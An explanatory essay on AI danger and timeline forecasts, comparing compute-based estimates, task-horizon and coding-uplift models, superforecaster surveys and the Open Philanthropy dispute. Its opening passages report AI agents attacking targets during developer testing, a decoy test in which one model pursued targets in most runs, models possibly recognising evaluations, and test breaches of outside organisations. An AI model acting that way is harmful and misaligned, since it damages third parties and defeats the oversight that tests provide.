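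This is a real case of the milder kind of loss of control. It happened inside a developer's own testing, so the harm did not require a public release or a malicious customer. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Afterwards it paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back some larger runs for longer.

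OpenAI later built a test with decoy targets, based on the hardest tasks its agents had faced. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the more capable attacker, so danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. A good result in such a test is not conclusive, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists the possibility that this happens more often than it believes among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

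Anthropic has had similar failures. Its models broke into three outside organisations because of badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

People have also tried to misuse these systems. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic had also blocked attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance. These cases show that some people want this kind of help, but not that anyone got far enough to build a weapon. Blocking an account also does not establish what its owner intended, because ordinary biology overlaps with weapons research.

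Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen.

In cybersecurity, the same ability can cause or prevent harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* describes a group that used ChatGPT to develop a complete attack on the Chrome browser and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. Criminals with the same attack could have done far more than $250,000 of damage.

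### The damage so far, and the growth so far

None of these incidents caused a loss close to $100 billion. The largest loss mentioned so far is the theft of $6 billion from Binance in October 2026, reported by The Business Times. Even if the whole loss were attributed to AI, it would be 6% of Hobbhahn's figure. A running total is harder to check because it depends on how much of each fraud or intrusion to attribute to AI.

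The world economy isn't growing at anything like 20–30% a year either, which is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed it. But growth figures are almost useless for measuring danger, because $100 billion of damage is about 0.1% of a year's world output and could easily be hidden by normal year-to-year changes in growth.

The record supports different conclusions for different harms.

| Harm | Has AI become dangerous before becoming transformative? |
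|---|---|
| Small-scale fraud, intrusion and other misuse | Yes, because these harms have already happened |
| Severe cyberattack | Probably yes for ability, on OpenAI's Critical rating and AISI's tests, but no known attack has caused damage on that scale |
| Attack with a known biological weapon | Unclear. Developers apply their thresholds as a precaution, and the novice trial found no significant benefit |
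| Attack with a new biological weapon | Not yet, on Anthropic's judgement, although it found Mythos 5 a close case |
| Loss of human control | Yes for brief incidents with limited damage. There is no evidence of an AI that people cannot shut down |
| Seizure of power | No evidence in either direction |

There has not yet been a $100 billion cyberattack. This may be because safeguards and restricted access are working, because defenders are fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, or because tests against undefended networks exaggerate what models can do to real ones. Attackers have also had little time to use a model as capable as Astra, which has been public only since September 2026.

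If OpenAI's Critical rating is right, AI became able to contribute to cyber damage on Hobbhahn's scale about seven years before 2033, the year by which he wouldn't have been very surprised to see it. That was also about ten years before his median date for affordable compute, and about five years before the 2031 date implied by measured growth. The last two gaps are roughly consistent with his guess that AI would become dangerous 5 to 15 years before it became transformative. But they only run to the date when someone could afford the compute, and the gap to transformative AI itself could be longer or shorter.

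## How surveys, forecasts and their readers merge the dates

Hobbhahn's 2036 and the 2031 implied by measured growth are both estimates of when compute becomes affordable. Most other published forecasts predict when an AI will be able to do something, and forecasters choose different abilities. When the forecasts are listed side by side, their years look like competing answers to the same question.

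AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of experts, and the website Metaculus combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April figures, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest, from November. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, gives his own medians beside Cotra's in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

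| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
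| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Cotra | An AI company would lose more by giving up its AI than its human researchers | early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Nearly the same event | early 2031 |
| Cotra | The same comparison for everything that goes into producing AI | mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | The same, plus everything that goes into winning wars | late 2034 |
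| Lifland, January 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | January 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

None of these is a date for affordable compute. Lifland's January 2035 is only about a year from Hobbhahn's 2036, but the two forecasts don't agree. Lifland was dating a finished system, so on his forecast somebody must have been able to pay for its training well before 2035. The system also wouldn't have to make the economy grow by 20–30% a year. By April, Lifland had moved his date about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2033.

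The expert panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will exist before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050.

A small change in wording can change a forecast. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading AI company would lose more by going back to the AI of 2020 than by firing its human researchers. He gives perhaps a 26% chance that, by then, firing them would slow the work by only about 5%. He has also changed his figure for this stricter event in response to news, cutting it from about 25% to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

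### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project also forecasts with effective compute, but it estimates the requirement from the performance of existing AI systems instead of from biology. Its original method used METR's time horizons. The forecaster decides how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder, then uses the measured relation between horizon and effective compute to find how much compute such an AI needs. The rest of the model estimates when a developer will reach that amount, allowing for AI that speeds up its own development.

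In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened the tasks he required an AI to complete 80% of the time from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5.

Suppose an AI can now complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time, and a working year is 2,000 hours. The length of task it can complete at that rate must double ten times to reach one working year and about eleven and a half times to reach three.

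| Task length required | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 64 months | 46 months |
| 1 year | 55 months | 40 months |

Together, the two changes save about two years here, mostly from the faster doubling. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect each one to be easier than the last, because an AI that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes can keep working on a task of any length. If the first doubling took 4 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the AI would reach a one-year horizon after 26 months instead of 40. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the horizon would be infinite by then.

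In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) count this disagreement among the method's "huge weaknesses". Another is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 4 months, the ends of that interval are 15 months apart. The choice of tasks matters even more. Greenblatt estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks.

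In August the group therefore added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In its simple form, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the wait is

t = D × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

where D is the doubling time, U₀ is today's uplift and U₁ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give. Kokotajlo's estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is roughly May 2028.

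The result depends heavily on the uplift, U₀, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its sample was biased towards low values. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, but may have overestimated it. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

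The group's third method extrapolates the leading developer's revenue to the level that an Automated Coder might bring in. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached it.

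The forecasts changed again within three months. METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought an error was very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

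### The tournament's 35% and 3.75%

Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave answers that imply very different forecasts for two of these dates. They made up 80 of the 169 participants. When Hadshar ran Cotra's model with their inputs, the probability that the training compute for transformative AI would be available by 2070 was about 35%. When asked directly in a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI itself by 2070.

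The 35% is the chance that somebody can afford the compute, whereas the survey's figure is the chance of TAI, which it defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous annual high. If the superforecasters accepted the 35% and thought that no other route could work, they must have given affordable compute only about an 11% chance of leading to such growth by 2070.

The participants probably didn't accept the 35%. Hadshar's run kept Cotra's compute requirement, and Hadshar thinks the participants were unlikely to agree with it. Someone who thought affordable compute had a 50% chance of leading to rapid growth would need only a 7.5% probability of affordable compute to reach 3.75%.

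Scepticism about growth explains part of the gap. The same superforecasters gave a 13% probability by 2070 to AGI, which the survey defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They apparently thought AI could reach that level by 2070 without producing 15% growth in any year up to then.

The 35% also combines the median answers to separate questions, so it isn't any one person's forecast. Some of the direct answers contradict each other too. The superforecasters gave 3.75% to growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% to the same event by 2100, though the probability can't be lower for the later deadline, which includes the earlier one. The experts gave 16% and 10%. These slips show that people answered carelessly, but the superforecasters' inconsistency of less than one percentage point can't explain a gap of more than thirty.

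The most likely explanation is that the superforecasters doubted both Cotra's compute requirement and the step from AI to growth. That is an interpretation, because nobody asked them for the probabilities that would separate the two doubts.

Later events are evidence against their view of compute, though not necessarily against their view of growth. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the discussion site LessWrong recalls them expecting the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. If the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI passed the 2050 figure about 25 years early.

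### Why the dates run together

The examples below are on record, but the reasons drawn from them are interpretation.

People merge the dates partly because the field uses the word "timelines" for almost any forecast about advanced AI. Hadshar describes the output of Cotra's model as the probability that the compute is "attainable", but elsewhere in the same post she calls it a probability of transformative AI (TAI) and refers to "median TAI timelines". The superforecasters' inputs imply that the compute becomes affordable around 2090, but a reader who sees only her summary would think they imply that transformative AI arrives around then.

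The AI Futures Project similarly didn't make clear until August 2026 whether its forecasts were for what would actually happen or for what would happen if developers went as fast as technically possible. Its supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. All its forecasts now assume the fastest feasible pace, so anyone estimating when a Superhuman AI Researcher will actually arrive has to allow separately for pauses like OpenAI's in the summer of 2026.

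Forecasters also use compute as a stand-in for ability. The AI Futures model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to an AI system's score on Epoch AI's index. Under that assumption, predicting when a given amount of effective compute will be reached also predicts when a given level of ability will be reached. AI Futures says that treating training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught", and its website now shows the index by default.

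More gets lost when people summarise a forecast from memory. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, writes that Cotra's estimate put the median for AGI thirty years away. Her model estimated when the compute for TAI would be affordable, so his summary replaces affordable compute with arrival, and TAI with AGI. Cotra made the first change easy by giving 2050 as her own median for the arrival of TAI. Matthew Barnett objected to the second, pointing out that her definition of TAI is very demanding, and said his own median for it was still around 2045.

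Some readers take a median date to mean that the years before it are safe. When Cotra revised her median in 2022, Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum in a post titled *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader, Yonatan Cale, suggested adding the word "median" and the 15% probability by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think "we're ok until 2040". Stein-Perlman replied that the original title had included "median", but he had dropped the word to keep "2040" visible because the forum's front page cut titles off after one line.

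Planners and storytellers also need a particular year. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives readers something specific to examine. Yudkowsky thought the title would damage the project's credibility once 2027 came. A member of the project answered that the scenario had never been a confident prediction, and that it followed a plausible course of events, roughly the most likely one.

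### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2050

Besides discussing terminology in his 2025 post, Yudkowsky said he believed that Open Philanthropy had let a median timeline of thirty years or more, and a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe, control its funding and public statements. He asked people who knew the organisation for evidence that he was wrong, but said he wouldn't count internal debate or a public statement that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

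He explained why with an analogy. A ship has hit an iceberg, and someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats. A man in an expensive suit then says his expert analysis gives a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. He has mentioned the early risk, but the passengers stop hurrying. One reply was that Open Philanthropy was also among the main funders of work that assumed the danger would come sooner.

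Several people disputed his account of what others believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, described a 2017 exercise in which colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, which put the group's median at 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

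These replies are good evidence that Oxford researchers did not agree on one late date. But Ord's colleagues were estimating when AGI would arrive, while Cotra was estimating when TAI would, so some of the sixteen-year gap between 2034 and 2050 may come from the different definitions.

The question of funding is harder to settle. One commenter on LessWrong thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios with earlier dates or higher risks than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those cases. Someone who had worked on Davidson's takeoff report added that its basic model existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made short forecasts popular. Both people had inside knowledge, but a list of grants with the reasons for each would be better evidence.

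If the commenter is right, the organisation was preparing for the earlier dates in the distribution, which was sounder than planning around the median. Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity would still apply, because outsiders saw the 2050 date but not the reasoning behind each grant.

Both sides also compared different events when they tried to decide whose forecast had held up better. A LessWrong commenter guessed that Cotra's 2050 date for TAI corresponded to about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter compared this with Yudkowsky's 2017 bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and didn't think it obvious that Cotra's forecast had aged worse. The commenter put the danger after TAI, whereas Hobbhahn put it before, because the commenter's scenario requires an AI that doesn't need people. Yudkowsky replied that saying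 "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things.

Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that nobody can yet call the forecasts wrong, because neither AGI nor the catastrophe has happened. But Cotra's inputs can already be checked, and measured algorithmic progress shows that her date for affordable compute was too late. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of that error, while Barnett's date of 2045 for economic transformation is still possible.

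### When one date might be enough

The best defence of merging the dates is Cotra's 2022 argument that AI able to automate AI research would quickly bring about the later developments. If she is right, a forecaster could, for most purposes, use the same year for the first automated researcher and everything that follows.

METR's findings at Anthropic make this more plausible than it was in 2022. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

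A constant twofold speed-up isn't enough, because ten years of work would still take five. If research started at twice the old rate and its speed then doubled every year, the same work would take a little over two years. The defence therefore depends on whether the acceleration continues, which a single estimate of the current speed-up can't establish.

Greenblatt forecasts when AI will contribute more to AI research than people do and when it will match top experts at nearly everything. His median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart, but if the first happens before 2035, he expects the second about 1.75 years later. As with Hobbhahn's dates, subtracting one median from the other gives the wrong gap.

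Fast research might also produce powerful AI before the compute for TAI becomes affordable. A Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 would be about four years ahead of the 2031 date for affordable compute. It would then improve algorithms and bring that date forward, so affordable compute would be partly a result of powerful AI rather than a condition for it. This inference combines two separate forecasts and assumes that the compute requirement behind the 2031 date is about right.

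The economy would still need time to build factories and robots and reorganise firms, and a deliberate slowdown could separate the dates again. Faster research also can't change when existing dangers arrived. OpenAI declared Astra's cyber abilities Critical in September 2026, before any event in the table of forecasts had happened.
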